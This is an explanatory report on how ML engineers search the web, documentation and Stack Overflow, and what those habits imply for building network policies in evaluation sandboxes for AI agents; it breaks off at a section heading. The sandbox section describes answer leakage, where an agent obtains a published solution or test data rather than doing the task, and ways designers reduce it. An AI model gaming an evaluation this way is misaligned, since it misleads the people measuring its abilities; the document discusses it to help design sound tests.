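# How machine learning engineers use online resources, and what this implies for evaluation sandboxes

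## What ML engineers look up, and how researchers measure it

A machine learning (ML) engineer is anyone who builds, trains, adapts or deploys machine learning models as part of their work, whatever their job title. ML engineers rely on the internet for much of this work. They search for error messages, read documentation, install software libraries and download models that other people have trained. Increasingly, they also ask AI assistants, meaning chatbots or coding tools based on language models. Researchers have studied habits like these for more than fifteen years, mostly among programmers in general. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2025) reports that software practitioners spend about 32% of their day seeking and using information, though it cites this figure as background and did not measure it.

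Research on what ML engineers look up is now also useful for designing tests of AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands and using tools, with little or no human help. Companies and research groups test agents on ML work, and whoever builds such a test has to decide how much of the internet to let the agent access.

### One working day

Suppose an engineer needs to sort incoming customer messages into ten categories, and has a few thousand messages that colleagues have already labelled. Training a language model from scratch would take far more text than that, and a lot of computing power, so she downloads a text classifier already trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. She gets it from a model hub, a public site that hosts pretrained models and datasets, such as Hugging Face. She then installs the libraries it needs from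 a package registry, a public server for software libraries (PyPI, for Python).

Then she starts training, and the program stops within seconds with an error about mismatched sizes. She pastes the message into a search engine, skims an answer written for an older version of the library, and then opens the official documentation for the function that loads the model. The downloaded classifier has an output layer for two categories, but she needs ten. The function has an option that replaces the old layer with an untrained one.

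Training now runs. In the afternoon she notices that the model hardly ever predicts the two rarest categories, and she asks an AI assistant how to give rare examples more weight. She trains the model again and tests it on messages she had held back from training. She then looks up which measure of accuracy suits unbalanced categories, and before going home she reads a guide to packaging the model to run on the company's servers.

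### The stages of the work

Researchers divide machine learning work into stages but have not settled on how many. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) notes that no scheme is universally accepted, but that the competing schemes share a basic sequence of data work followed by model work. The most detailed account, *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), comes from Microsoft and describes nine stages. In the first, model requirements, designers decide what machine learning can feasibly do for a product and which type of model suits the problem. The next eight are data collection, data cleaning, data labelling, feature engineering (extracting and selecting the informative parts of the data), training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring for errors once the model is in use.

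Six headings are enough to classify what people look up: data, model choice, training, debugging, evaluation and deployment. Debugging is not one of the nine, presumably because errors occur in all of them.

The stages do not run in a fixed order. In Amershi and colleagues' workflow, a team can return from evaluation or monitoring to any earlier stage, and the engineer above went back to training when the rare categories failed. She could not have looked everything up in the morning because she didn't yet know what would fail.

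Difficulties are also spread fairly evenly across the stages of ML work. *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025) includes a survey of 50 practitioners who build on rented ML services. Half reported difficulties with deployment, 42% with collecting and processing data, 40% with monitoring, 38% with training and 35% with testing. The gaps between stages amount to a handful of respondents, too few to rank the stages by difficulty. But a test that covers only training leaves out much of what practitioners find hard.

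### Looking things up and downloading things

The engineer used the internet to look up information (the old answer, the documentation page, the assistant's advice) and to download artefacts, meaning files that her own program then used (the classifier and the libraries). Coban, Chrestin and Lichter (2026), in *Knowledge Reuse in ML Prototyping*, similarly distinguish the concepts and instructions that ML developers look up from the "executable" knowledge they run. Copying a few lines of code from an answer falls somewhere between the two. An engineer who cannot look something up can often work from memory, or guess and try again, though this takes longer. But nobody can recall a pretrained model from memory, so without the download she would have to do a different project.

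Both kinds of reliance appear in the largest available record of what people search for. *Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks* (Rao, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) sorted six million software-related Bing queries by purpose. (The paper first came out in 2019, but its current version uses queries from the first half of May 2020.) Debugging made up 21.5%, how-to questions 19%, learning about a topic 18.5%, questions about a particular programming interface 17.7%, and installation 12%. The remaining 11% came from people searching for a site they already had in mind. The two kinds of reliance are sometimes linked, as 14% of installation queries came after a debugging query, which Rao and colleagues interpret as people fixing an error by installing a missing package. The 12% surely understates downloading, because an engineer who knows a library's name can install it with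 one command, without searching.

### Five ways to study it

Those percentages come from a search log, one of five methods researchers use. The others are surveys, interviews and diaries, collections of public posts, and laboratory observation. Their results differ in places, mostly because of the methods themselves.

A search log is large, but it records only what people typed and clicked, not who they were or why they searched. Rao and colleagues assigned purposes by keyword, so a query containing "install", "download" or "buy" counts as installation. Their examples include "install zoom app" and "excel text functions", which an office worker could have typed as easily as a programmer. Some queries are about ML libraries, such as one comparing Keras with PyTorch, but the categories do not separate ML from other programming.

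Logs are even weaker evidence of whether a search worked. Rao and colleagues call a search successful if the user stays on the last page they clicked for more than 30 seconds. They also use time spent on pages to estimate effort, so a long visit counts as evidence of both success and difficulty. Rahman, Barson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating How Developers Use General-Purpose Web-Search for Code Retrieval*, used a browser plugin to record 149,610 Google queries by 310 developers, and they treat extra time as extra effort. Both teams conclude that general search engines handle programming queries less well than other queries, but Rao's team bases this on shorter visits and Rahman's on longer searches. The conclusion may well be right, but it would be more convincing if the two teams had agreed beforehand on how to identify a bad search.

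Outsiders can rarely check studies of search logs, because privacy law keeps the logs private. According to *Using clarification questions to improve software developers' Web search* (2022), Rao's group later released an anonymised set of more than 11,000 queries. Those queries concern C# and Java, whereas most ML work is in Python.

Surveys let researchers ask people directly about their backgrounds and problems. Amershi and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of Microsoft's internal mailing lists on AI and ML, and 551 (about 13%) responded. Of these, 42% worked in data and applied science, 32% in software engineering and 17% in program management, so job title is a poor guide to who works on ML. People with spare time or a grievance may be more likely to reply, and the answers don't show how much this biases the results. Respondents also have to rely on memory, so they can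 report that deployment is painful but not how many web pages they opened on a given day.

Interviews reveal people's reasons. In research on how teams monitor ML systems, they are the most common method, while surveys cover the most people, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026). But interview studies have few participants, who may remember their behavior as better than it was; Coban and colleagues warn of both problems in their own study. A diary shortens the time between doing something and reporting it. In *How Programmers Find Online Learning Resources*, Arya, Guo and Robillard asked programmers learning a new technology to record every search for five days, including each step and the thought behind it. Each participant then re-enacted two of the searches in an interview. The ten participants produced 115 usable diary entries.

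The diary entries, though few, include details that the much larger search logs miss. In four cases the participant found the answer in the list of search results without opening a page, which counts as a failure under the 30-second rule. Another participant, who was learning the ML library Torch, skipped results from Stack Overflow, the public question-and-answer site for programmers, because they wanted to rely on the official documentation. A log would record the click on the documentation but not the preference behind it. The diaries also give a different mix of needs: 14 of 151 questions (9%) were about debugging, compared with 21.5% on Bing. This is probably because the participants were learners, and people who are new to a tool ask what things are and how to do them. Ten learners are too few to establish how common anything is, and having to write up every search may discourage some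 searches.

Public posts are the easiest material to get. Researchers can collect thousands of questions from Stack Overflow or a software project's bug reports, with their dates and replies, and "mine" them for patterns. These collections contain only questions that people chose to ask in public. A person who finds an existing answer normally writes nothing. Arya's participants opened 215 pages, 41 of which were Stack Overflow posts, but reading a post adds at most one to its view counter. The engineer with the mismatched sizes left no trace either, and she would be unlikely to post a question that revealed her employer's customer messages. Mined posts are therefore good evidence of where existing help was not enough, but not of how often people need a given kind of help.

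In a laboratory, researchers can watch the whole process. In *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming*, Brandt, Guo and colleagues (2009) had 20 programmers build an online chat room to five specifications and observed their use of the web. Participants went online to learn new skills, clarify things they half knew, and remind themselves of details they had not bothered to memorise. Those reminders would be hard to discover from forum posts, since people rarely ask about details they have already looked up many times.

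Brandt and colleagues worried that the researchers had chosen the task, so they also analysed about 100,000 queries made to a programming portal over a month, to see whether the same intentions appeared outside the laboratory. Watching people at their real jobs would be better still. Singer and Lethbridge (1997), in *Methods for studying maintenance activities*, found that observation gives an accurate picture of the work, but that the data are too dense to analyse easily. Yates (2012) reports that companies also hesitate to let observers in because of deadlines and security. Researchers therefore probably know least about the engineers whose work is most confidential.

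### Information foraging theory

Many of these researchers use information foraging theory to explain why someone opens one page and ignores another. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) adapted the theory from biology, where similar models describe how an animal divides its time between patches of food. A person seeking information does best by maximizing the rate R = U / (Ts + Th), where U is the value of the information gained, Ts is the time spent searching for sources and Th is the time spent working through them. The value depends on the task. For example, a page about mismatched sizes is useful to an engineer while she is fixing a crash they caused, but not once she has fixed it. The formula implies that she does best by leaving a source once its yield per minute drops to the average for the surroundings, and by using a poorer kind of source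 only if it yields at least as much per minute as the better kinds do on average.

Pirolli and Card do not assume that people make this calculation, or that they have the information to do it. Henley (2021) explains in *A theory of how developers seek information* that people instead compare their own estimates of value and effort, which they base on cues such as a title or a link (the "scent" of a source). These estimates are often wrong. In *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016) found that more than half of developers' choices about where to look next brought less value than they had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort. A visit to a page is therefore evidence that the page looked promising, but only weak evidence that it helped.

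Researchers also use the theory to infer what logs don't record. *Beyond the Click* (2026) describes six labels, based on the theory, for the likely reasoning behind a logged action. The theory may not remain influential, however. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that generative AI undermines its picture of people as gatherers of information that others have left behind.

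### What an evaluation sandbox is

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI agent attempts a test task. Its builders choose the files, programs and hardware, and set a network policy that specifies which outside addresses the sandbox can reach. The policy can range from no connection to full web access.

Suppose an agent gets the message-sorting task with no internet connection. It cannot download the classifier or the libraries, so unless the sandbox's builders included them, it has the harder job of training a model from scratch. If the builders did include them, they also chose the model for the agent, and choosing a model is one of the stages of the work. When the size error appears, the agent has to recall the right option from its training or find it by trial and error. A low score under these conditions may be a poor measure of how the agent would do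 with the engineer's online resources.

Access to the open web creates the opposite risk. Sandbox builders often need tasks with known answers, and a task taken from a public competition or code repository may have a finished solution online. Answer leakage occurs when an agent obtains the solution or the test data instead of doing the work. The engineer couldn't have done this, because nobody had published a classifier for her employer's ten categories. If an agent lacks resources that engineers always have, or has answers that they never have, its score measures performance at a different job from theirs. A single sandbox can have both faults, and the final score doesn't show which one affected it more.

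Sandbox builders can control software downloads and access to documentation separately. They can keep a local copy of a package registry inside the sandbox and block everything else, which permits downloads but prevents looking things up, or they can supply documentation and no new software. Foraging theory suggests that any such restriction may have side effects, because removing the best sources makes poorer ones worth using. An agent that cannot reach a library's documentation may work out the option it needs from the source code on the sandbox's disk. An engineer could do the same, but has less reason to when the documentation is a minute away.

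## Web search during development

Engineers usually reach a library's documentation through a search engine. Researchers have followed such searches from the first query to the resulting code. Most of these studies cover programmers in general, and most predate the common use of AI assistants, but one recent interview study covers ML developers.

### Time spent searching

Brandt and colleagues watched programmers build a chat room. The programmers spent 19% of their programming time on the web (25.5 of 135 minutes) and went online 18 times each on average. Half of these visits lasted less than 47 seconds and together took up 14% of the time online, while the longest 10% took up 41%.

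These participants were students, and 13 of the 20 called themselves novices in at least one of the technologies they needed. Professionals spend a similar share of their time on web search. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2017), in *What do developers search for on the web?*, recorded the computer activity of 60 developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks. The median developer spent 15% of working time on searches and the pages they led to. A project manager who was busy planning spent the least, 5%, and a recent graduate on her first project spent the most, 35%. The 60 developers made 12,051 queries, about 200 each.

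If ML engineers are similar, an evaluation sandbox without web access removes a resource they use for about a sixth of their working time. The loss could be larger or smaller than this share of time, since a ten-second lookup may save an hour of guessing and a long tutorial may be useless.

### The query

How people phrase a query depends on how much they already know. One of Brandt's participants had never used AJAX, a technique for updating part of a web page, and typed "update web page without reloading php". Another knew the database language SQL well but had forgotten where one clause goes, so he typed "mysql order by" and returned to his code within ten seconds.

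Other participants knew what they wanted but had the wrong name for it. Several searched for "javascript thread", although JavaScript has no threads, and all of them quickly found a forum or blog post that named the function they needed. The search worked because other people had used the same wrong word, and official documentation is unlikely to use it. A sandbox that supplies only official documentation would therefore be least helpful to someone who doesn't know the right term.

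Brandt and colleagues also classified 252 search sessions by hand from the log of a programming portal, judging 78% to be reminders and 22% to be attempts to learn something new. In the reminder group, 56% of sessions began with a query made up only of code terms, compared with 21% in the learning group. This difference is partly circular, because the researchers used the wording of the query as one clue to its purpose. They also sampled only users with at least ten sessions, who probably needed reminders more often than newcomers would.

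Programming queries tend to be longer than other queries. In the browser-plugin log that Rahman and colleagues analysed, 59% of queries concerned code, and these averaged 4.7 words, compared with 2.3 for the rest. Rao and colleagues found a smaller gap on Bing (5.2 words against 3.8) and attribute much of it to people pasting in whole error messages. The developers in Xia's study also pasted in error messages, almost always into a general search engine. They entered code or an error message in the search box of Stack Overflow or its Chinese counterpart CSDN in only ten queries, even though most of the answers were on such sites.

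Engineers can paste an error message into a search, but many problems produce no message, and these seem to be harder to search for. From search logs and interviews with 12 senior developers, Xia and colleagues compiled a list of 34 kinds of search task, which 235 software engineers then rated for frequency and difficulty. The most frequent were searches for the meaning of unknown terms, explanations of error messages, reusable code, solutions to common bugs, and suitable libraries. The most difficult included searches about slow programs and about bugs in concurrent programs. The logs contained no queries about slow programs, and one interviewee explained that such problems are hard to put into words. ML engineers often have this difficulty, for example when a model trains without an error but hardly ever predicts the rare categories.

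Searches for public datasets to test a new algorithm on were also rated among the most difficult. Only one of the 12 interviewees, an algorithm developer, had mentioned them, so most of the people who rated this task probably had little practice at it. ML engineers routinely look for data, so studies of general developers are likely to understate how often ML engineers do it and may overstate how hard they find it.

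### Choosing among the results

Search engines rarely lead to one authoritative page. In *Where does Google find API documentation?*, Treude and Aniche searched Google for the elements of ten popular APIs (application programming interfaces, the functions and classes a library offers programmers). They found the documentation scattered over many sources, with Stack Overflow and the code-hosting site GitHub prominent among them.

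Brandt's participants opened several results in separate tabs and skimmed them. Some judged a page by how many advertisements it had, or by whether its code had syntax highlighting. One avoided pages that advertised "free scripts!" because she thought good developers did not write like that. Information foraging theory predicts that people will use easy-to-check cues like these, but they are weak evidence of whether the code works.

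People open different pages depending on why they are searching. In the hand-classified sessions, official API pages received 31% of clicks when users wanted a reminder but only 10% when they were learning. Learners went more often to third-party tutorials and articles. In Rahman's log, users opened no page after 18% of code queries and 22% of other queries, in some cases presumably because the list of results already contained the answer.

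If a sandbox's allow-list (a network policy that blocks everything except named sites) included only official documentation sites, it would be more useful for reminders than for learning. It would also block search engines, so an agent would have to know or guess which page to open.

### Trying what was found

Brandt's participants often ran a promising tutorial's code before reading the explanation. One said it took less effort to try the first code he found and see how useful it was than to read all the text. Another copied four lines that he did not fully understand, deleted two, changed the names and values, and tested the result within 90 seconds. Participants copied and pasted about a third of the code in their finished projects from the web, usually about ten lines at a time.

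When participants already understood the idea and needed only the details, they tended to trust copied code and left testing until later. The code was usually correct, but they made small mistakes when adapting it, such as renaming a variable in some places but not others. By the time the bug appeared, they had written more code, and they looked for the fault in the newer code. A search that seemed successful can therefore lead to an hour of debugging later.

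Programmers can also fix errors quickly without understanding them. One participant pasted a cryptic error message into a search engine and found a forum post that showed the wrong line of code next to the right one. He corrected his program without learning what had caused the error.

Three of the 20 participants found a complete chat room online and downloaded it. Brandt and colleagues had expected this and allowed it, since they wanted to see how people program when they can use anything they find. They had made one of the five required features unusual, asking that the chat room show only the last ten messages, so that even someone who downloaded the rest would have to do some programming. Designers of AI evaluations face the same problem of answer leakage, and adding an unusual requirement is one way to reduce it without blocking web access. This works only as long as nobody publishes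 a solution that meets the requirement.

### The next query

If the first query fails, people change a word or two and try again. Users of the programming portal clicked on a result after 66% of refined queries, compared with 48% of the queries that came before a refinement, which suggests that refining helps. They averaged 1.45 queries per session, so they seldom needed to refine.

Rahman and colleagues found that people refine code queries about twice as often as other queries (34.9% against 17.0%). They grouped related queries into tasks, and 29% of code tasks took more than one query, compared with 9% of other tasks. The median code task took 2 minutes 53 seconds, compared with 1 minute 35 seconds for other tasks. Single queries hardly differed in duration (1 minute 20 seconds for code, 1 minute 4 seconds for others), and both kinds had a median of four page visits.

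Some of this gap probably comes from how Rahman's team defined a refinement, which was any query that shared at least one word with the query before it. Code queries are twice as long and use a smaller vocabulary, so two unrelated ones are more likely to share a word such as "c#". Each accidental match also joins two short tasks into one long one. The log is also a poor guide to ML work, because among the code queries that mentioned a programming language, 6,274 mentioned C# and 192 mentioned Python.

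On Bing, by contrast, software sessions contained fewer distinct queries than other sessions (2.2 against 3.1). This is consistent with Rahman's result because Rao and colleagues counted everything a person typed until a 30-minute pause as one session. A session could therefore include many queries on unrelated topics, such as films, recipes and train times, without any refinements.

The Bing data are more useful for showing how one need leads to another. How-to queries were followed by queries about a particular API in 33% of cases, by queries about a broader topic in 25%, and by debugging queries in 21%. Someone learns how to do a task, looks up the function for it, and then searches for the error it produces. After queries about a broader topic, debugging followed in only 8% of cases, presumably because people who are still reading have not yet run code that fails. A sandbox builder who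 chooses reference pages in advance can foresee the first of these needs fairly well, but the later ones depend on what goes wrong.

Rao's team also found that people stayed on the pages they opened 34 times as long after API queries as after installation queries, and 21 times as long after how-to queries. The team interprets the longer visits as a sign of greater effort. But Brandt's participants kept documentation open in browser tabs while they worked, so people may have spent much of that time writing code with the page in the background.

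### Searching code instead of the web

Programmers also search source code directly. Two studies of Google's internal tool for searching its own code, done about ten years apart, make it possible to see whether habits changed. Neither study concerns web search.

*How Developers Search for Code*, by Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum, reports 2013 data from 27 developers whose browsers had an extension that asked about their purpose just before a search. The developers averaged 12 queries per weekday, with a median of 6. Of their answers, 34% described a search for example code, usually to learn how to call a particular function. Another 26% concerned reading code to understand it, 16% finding where something was, and 16% finding out why something was failing or what a change would affect.

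These search sessions lasted a median of about a minute and a half, and the average query had fewer than two words. Developers who searched again without clicking on anything did so after a median of eight seconds, and three times out of four they had changed a single word.

*10 Years Later* (Stolee, Welp and colleagues, 2025) put the same question to a much larger group and received 1,286 answers. The share reading code to understand it rose from 26% to 37%, which was statistically significant. The share looking for examples fell from 34% to 28%, but this drop was not significant (p = 0.092), so it is weak evidence of a real decline. Questions about failures and side effects fell significantly, from 16% to 9%. Stolee's team suspects that developers had moved those searches into their code editors, where the survey did not appear.

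Two differences in method make even the statistically significant changes uncertain. The 2013 answers came from only 27 people, one of whom filled in 69 surveys, while the significance test assumes independent answers. The later survey appeared only after someone had clicked on a search result. In 2013, developers looking for a suitable library mostly read the list of results without clicking, so the later survey would have missed them. This rule probably also makes the tool look more successful than it was, since only 2% of respondents said they had not got what they wanted, and people who saw nothing worth clicking were never asked.

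AI assistants probably did not cause these changes, because the surveys ran from July 2022 to January 2023, before the developers routinely used them. Usage logs for over 100,000 people show a steady average of about seven queries per person per workday until mid-2024, so assistants had not visibly reduced this kind of search by then.

An agent can do this kind of search offline in the source code of the installed libraries, which is better suited to finding code in real use than standalone examples like those in tutorials. Of 57 Google developers who said what kind of example they wanted, 39 wanted code in real use and 25 wanted a standalone example (some wanted both).

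### What ML developers say they do

Coban and colleagues asked 18 ML developers how they would approach one small project. Twelve worked in industry and six in universities, and their ML experience ranged from six months to nine years. Between December 2024 and March 2025, one researcher interviewed each of them by video for 32 to 87 minutes.

Participants talked through how they would do an imaginary task, without writing any code. In the task, they had a map of a public building and a large set of walking patterns, each labelled as one of three groups or "other", and had to train a model to predict the group from a new pattern. Two researchers independently labelled the transcripts and counted how many people mentioned each practice.

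| | Mentioned in the interview | Participants (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| **Search tools** | Web search engine | 18 |
| | Search engine for scholarly papers | 10 |
| | AI assistant, such as ChatGPT | 9 |
| **Sources** | Colleague or expert | 17 |
| | Blog article | 16 |
| | Stack Overflow post | 14 |
| | Scientific paper | 11 |
| | Technical documentation | 10 |
| | Video | 10 |
| | Own code from earlier projects | 10 |
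| | Code repository | 9 |
| | Book | 6 |
| **Things sought** | ML algorithm | 12 |
| | Code snippet or repository | 12 |
| | General pattern for a solution | 11 |
| | Foundations, such as common metrics | 8 |
| | Terminology of the problem's field | 7 |
| | Step-by-step instructions | 6 |
| | ML library | 6 |
| | Pretrained model | 4 |

Everyone used a web search engine, as the general studies suggest. Their searches led them to a variety of sources, and more people mentioned blogs than documentation. They liked blogs for their clarity and practical examples, and Stack Overflow for the community's feedback on each answer. Documentation was more popular in industry (eight of 12) than in universities (two of six), while five of the six academics read scientific papers. Two people from industry found papers too specific.

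Colleagues ranked second, after the search engine, although some participants hesitated to interrupt them. Ten also went back to their own old code, when they could find it. Neither is on the open web, so even an agent with unrestricted internet access would lack two resources that most of these developers rely on.

Ten participants said they first look for something they can run, such as existing code that might solve the problem. This was especially common among the academics. One participant said it is often easier to understand why an existing solution works than to design one from scratch, and two did not care how it worked as long as it did. Eight said they first look for the idea behind a solution and then turn it into code. Some people did both, running the code first and then studying the idea. A sandbox that permits reading but not downloading would therefore hinder people who start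 with runnable code more than people who start with the idea.

All 18 participants judged what they found by its apparent quality. Seventeen considered whether it matched their own problem and data, and 15 checked that it would work with their existing software. Fourteen looked at how recent it was, and 14 at whether they recognised the author or publisher. Twelve considered feedback from other users. Participants would reject a solution that promised high performance if adapting it looked like too much work, for example because it was in another programming language.

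Fifteen of the 18, including all six academics, also judged code by trying it. Brandt's students had done the same 16 years earlier. They could see within seconds whether a few lines for a chat room worked, but a new training method may need hours of computing before its effect is visible. In a sandbox with web access and a tight limit on time or computing power, an agent could find many candidates but test only a few.

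Ten participants also relied on intuition. Coban and colleagues describe this as more pronounced in industry, but the counts are seven of 12 in industry and three of six in universities, so one more academic relying on intuition would have made the share higher in universities.

Similar caution applies to the whole study. Even in a random sample of 18, a count of nine would be compatible with anything from about a quarter to three quarters of all ML developers, and this sample was not random because the researchers recruited through professional networks. Very few practices came up in only one interview, so further interviews would probably have added little to the list of practices, but they could have changed the counts considerably. The counts also include only what people mentioned, so they may miss someone who watches videos every week but forgot to say so.

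The imagined task probably shaped the answers too. Because the program was imaginary, nobody had an error message to look up, although debugging was the largest class of software queries on Bing. Nobody had to deploy the model either. Only four people mentioned looking for a pretrained model, but more might have done so if the task had involved text or photographs instead of walking patterns in one particular building, which are an unusual kind of data. The results are best read as describing how ML developers begin a project.

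The date of the interviews matters most for the findings on AI assistants. Nine participants used assistants to search, and six used them to write code or summarise text. Both numbers would probably be higher now, since the interviews ended in March 2025, before today's agents existed.

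## Stack Overflow questions about ML

Most of the ML developers Coban and colleagues interviewed mentioned Stack Overflow as a source. Several research teams have sorted thousands of the site's ML questions to find out where developers get stuck.

### How the site works

A user posts a question, often with the code that failed, and adds tags such as "tensorflow" or "scikit-learn" (both ML libraries). Anyone can answer. Readers vote questions and answers up or down, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, which usually means it solved the problem. Posts stay online, so people with the same problem can later find the answer through a search engine.

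Far more people read Stack Overflow than write on it. In the company's *2024 Developer Survey*, 97.4% of about 60,000 respondents had visited the site, although the survey probably attracts the site's own users. *What Causes Exceptions in Machine Learning Applications?* (Ghadesi, Lamothe and Li, 2023) studied about 91,000 questions on seven Python ML libraries. The typical question had one answer and a few hundred views.

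The number of ML questions on Stack Overflow roughly doubled every year in the decade to 2018, according to *Why is Developing Machine Learning Applications Challenging?* (Alshangiti, Liu and colleagues). The site as a whole now gets fewer new questions, according to *AI's Share of a Shrinking Question Market* (Poleg), but the old ones are still available.

### Slow and missing answers

Alshangiti and colleagues compared 86,983 questions under 50 ML tags with questions under 5,000 tags from across the site. On average, 61% of the questions under an ML tag had no accepted answer, compared with 48% in the wider set. The median wait for an answer was 230 minutes for ML questions and 19 minutes for web development questions. Some askers never mark an answer as accepted, so the share of ML problems that went unsolved is lower than 61%. But ML questions were also more likely to get no reply.

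Including a stack trace, the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes, does not seem to bring help sooner. About one in eight of the questions that Ghadesi and colleagues studied contained one. TensorFlow users who included a trace waited a median of 5.8 hours for a first answer, compared with 1.9 hours for those who did not, and fewer of them accepted an answer (33% against 39%). Crashes may be harder to diagnose than the other things people ask about, which could explain the difference.

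Fang and Huang (2024), in *Math is a pain!*, studied the reasons for the long waits, using 22 hours of interviews and 131 survey responses from Stack Overflow users. They found that good ML questions are hard to write, that asking and answering take a lot of time for the benefit they bring, and that the ML community is spread across several platforms. The site had also become less welcoming, and newcomers found posting stressful, though less so as they gained experience. Alshangiti and colleagues give a shortage of experts as another reason. They judged the expertise of 50 ML users and 50 web development users from their profiles and found more novices and fewer experts in the ML group.

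Most of these reasons have little to do with how hard the problem is. A question about an easy problem can go unanswered because the asker left out a detail or someone who could answer it was on another forum. The share of questions without an accepted answer is therefore only a rough measure of difficulty.

Given this delay, an agent with a few hours to finish a task would gain little from posting a question, so the useful part of the site is the archive. A sandbox can provide this archive without a live connection because Stack Overflow releases its posts as a download, which Alshangiti and colleagues used for their study. Each post has a date, so a sandbox builder could leave out anything newer than the test task.

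### Which stages produce the most questions

Two papers sort popular ML questions by stage. *What Do Developers Ask About ML Libraries?* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,243 questions about ten libraries, all with a score of at least 5. Three doctoral students labelled every question independently and disagreed about only 177. *Towards Understanding Developers' Machine-Learning Challenges* (Hamidi, Antoniol and colleagues) draws on 43,950 questions tagged "machine-learning" from 2008 to 2020, of which the team labelled the 4,186 with a score above 3.

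| Subject of the question | Ten ML libraries (3,243 questions) | "machine-learning" tag (4,186 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model or library | part of building | 12% (with installation) |
| Preparing data and features | 20% | 9% data, 10% features |
| Building a model | 27% | 33% (with training and tuning) |
| Training | 18% | part of building |
| Tuning | 1% | part of building |
| Evaluation | 6% | 19% |
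| Prediction or deployment | 5% | 9% |
| Monitoring | no such category | 1% |
| Installation and other problems not specific to ML | 16% | 3% (without installation) |

The middle column gives the median share across the ten libraries, and questions in the right-hand column can have more than one label, so neither column is expected to add up to 100%. Building and training a model ranks first in both columns. The columns may differ on evaluation because people use the general "machine-learning" tag for questions about method and a library's own tag for questions about its functions.

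Islam and colleagues call the stage with the most questions the most difficult, but a stage can also attract questions because more people reach it. In their own data, for example, users of the H2O and Mahout libraries asked mostly about getting started and hardly at all about later stages. The team could not tell whether these users had no trouble later or had given up.

Alshangiti and colleagues looked instead at questions without an accepted answer. They labelled 684 questions from 50 people who had each asked at least ten. About half of those without an accepted answer were about data preparation or fell into a category that combined deployment with software setup. This figure again depends partly on how many questions each stage attracts. But the team also used all 86,983 questions to compare the share without an accepted answer in each topic. The topics with the highest shares included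 installing TensorFlow, running it on particular hardware, and saving models.

Hamidi and colleagues agree about deployment but not about data. They found no accepted answer for 36% of their Python questions about deployment, compared with 31% of all their Python questions and 23% of those about collecting and preparing data. They suggest that Python's many data libraries make data problems easier to solve than in other languages.

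The teams also classify installation differently. Islam's team counts it as a problem outside ML, Alshangiti's groups it with deployment, and Hamidi's groups it with choosing a model. A finding that deployment is hard may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of installing software. If a sandbox comes with a working set of libraries, the agent skips that difficulty.

Evidence on change over time is weaker. Hamidi and colleagues found that the number of high-scoring Python questions about model building fell from 231 in 2018 to 43 in 2020. The likelier explanation is that newer questions had had less time to collect votes, rather than that frameworks such as Keras had made the work easier, as the paper suggests. High-scoring Python questions of all kinds fell from 662 to 129 over the same period, while the total number of Python ML questions rose from 4,366 to 6,403. Model building made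 up about a third of the high-scoring questions in both years.

Most questions are about how to use the tools. Alshangiti and colleagues judged that 66% of their 684 questions needed only implementation knowledge, such as which function to call, while 31% needed an understanding of ML concepts and 3% needed both. By their definition, a library's documentation or an experienced user could supply implementation knowledge. This suggests that offline documentation would help an agent with many common problems, although the people asking these questions could presumably read the documentation and still got stuck.

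All four samples end by December 2020, and some of the libraries they cover, such as Caffe and Theano, have since fallen out of use. Only 236 of the questions in Ghadesi and colleagues' collection concerned Hugging Face's libraries, so the studies contain little about adapting pretrained language models. Later studies apply the same method to newer tools. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025), for example, covers 2,874 posts.

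### A shape error and a version error

Two real questions show what an agent could solve without network access. ML libraries store data in tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions, and each operation accepts only certain shapes. In a case from Islam and colleagues, a TensorFlow program stopped because it received a tensor of shape (64, 64, 3) where it needed (?, 64, 64, 3).

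The numbers 64, 64 and 3 fit a colour picture 64 pixels high and 64 wide, with three colour values for each pixel. The question mark stands for the number of pictures in a batch, because TensorFlow normally processes several at once. The program supplied a single picture without that dimension. Reshaping it to (1, 64, 64, 3), a batch of one, makes the shapes match.

To find this fix, an agent needs the two shapes, the convention that the first dimension counts the pictures, and a function that adds a dimension. The error message contains both shapes, a language model has very probably learned such a common convention in training, and the installed library's built-in help describes the function. The agent can then find the fix and rerun the program to check it in a container with no network access.

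Some shape errors also depend on the user's own data. Another asker had declared the input to a Keras model as (31, 3), and the accepted answer changed it to (32, 1). No documentation page could supply those numbers, but an agent can print the shape of its data, online or offline. Ghadesi and colleagues point out that these error messages include numbers specific to one program, so a person who searches for the whole message can miss an identical problem with different numbers.

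Version errors are harder to solve offline. In a case from Ghadesi and colleagues, a developer tried to convert a Keras model to Core ML, Apple's format for running models on its devices. The conversion failed with an error message about an unexpected argument, "learning_rate". The message contained nothing about versions, but the conversion had failed because the developer created the model with one set of library versions and was converting it with another. Using the same versions of Keras and TensorFlow for both steps solved the problem.

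An agent in a closed container could list the installed package versions and might guess that they did not match, but it could install the right ones only if the sandbox's builder had stored them. A full offline copy of Stack Overflow would explain the mismatch but not supply the packages. To reproduce this part of the work, a sandbox needs access to a package registry or a local copy that includes old versions.

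In the same study, a developer loading CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, got an obscure error because Google Drive had reached its download limit. Such an error cannot occur offline, so an agent never has to deal with it if the data are already in the sandbox.

Ghadesi and colleagues also found that askers accepted an answer to 38% of questions about crashes caused by data with the wrong shape, type or format, after a median of 2.7 hours. For problems with locating and running external Python modules, the share was 26%, after a median of 13 hours. For package installation it was 47%, but the median time to an accepted answer was 76 hours, although a first reply typically came within two hours. Package installation questions also had the most views of any kind, with a median of 1,312. There were only 30 of them, so the figures are rough, but they are consistent with a problem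 that many people share and that often takes several attempts to fix.

### Code copied into notebooks

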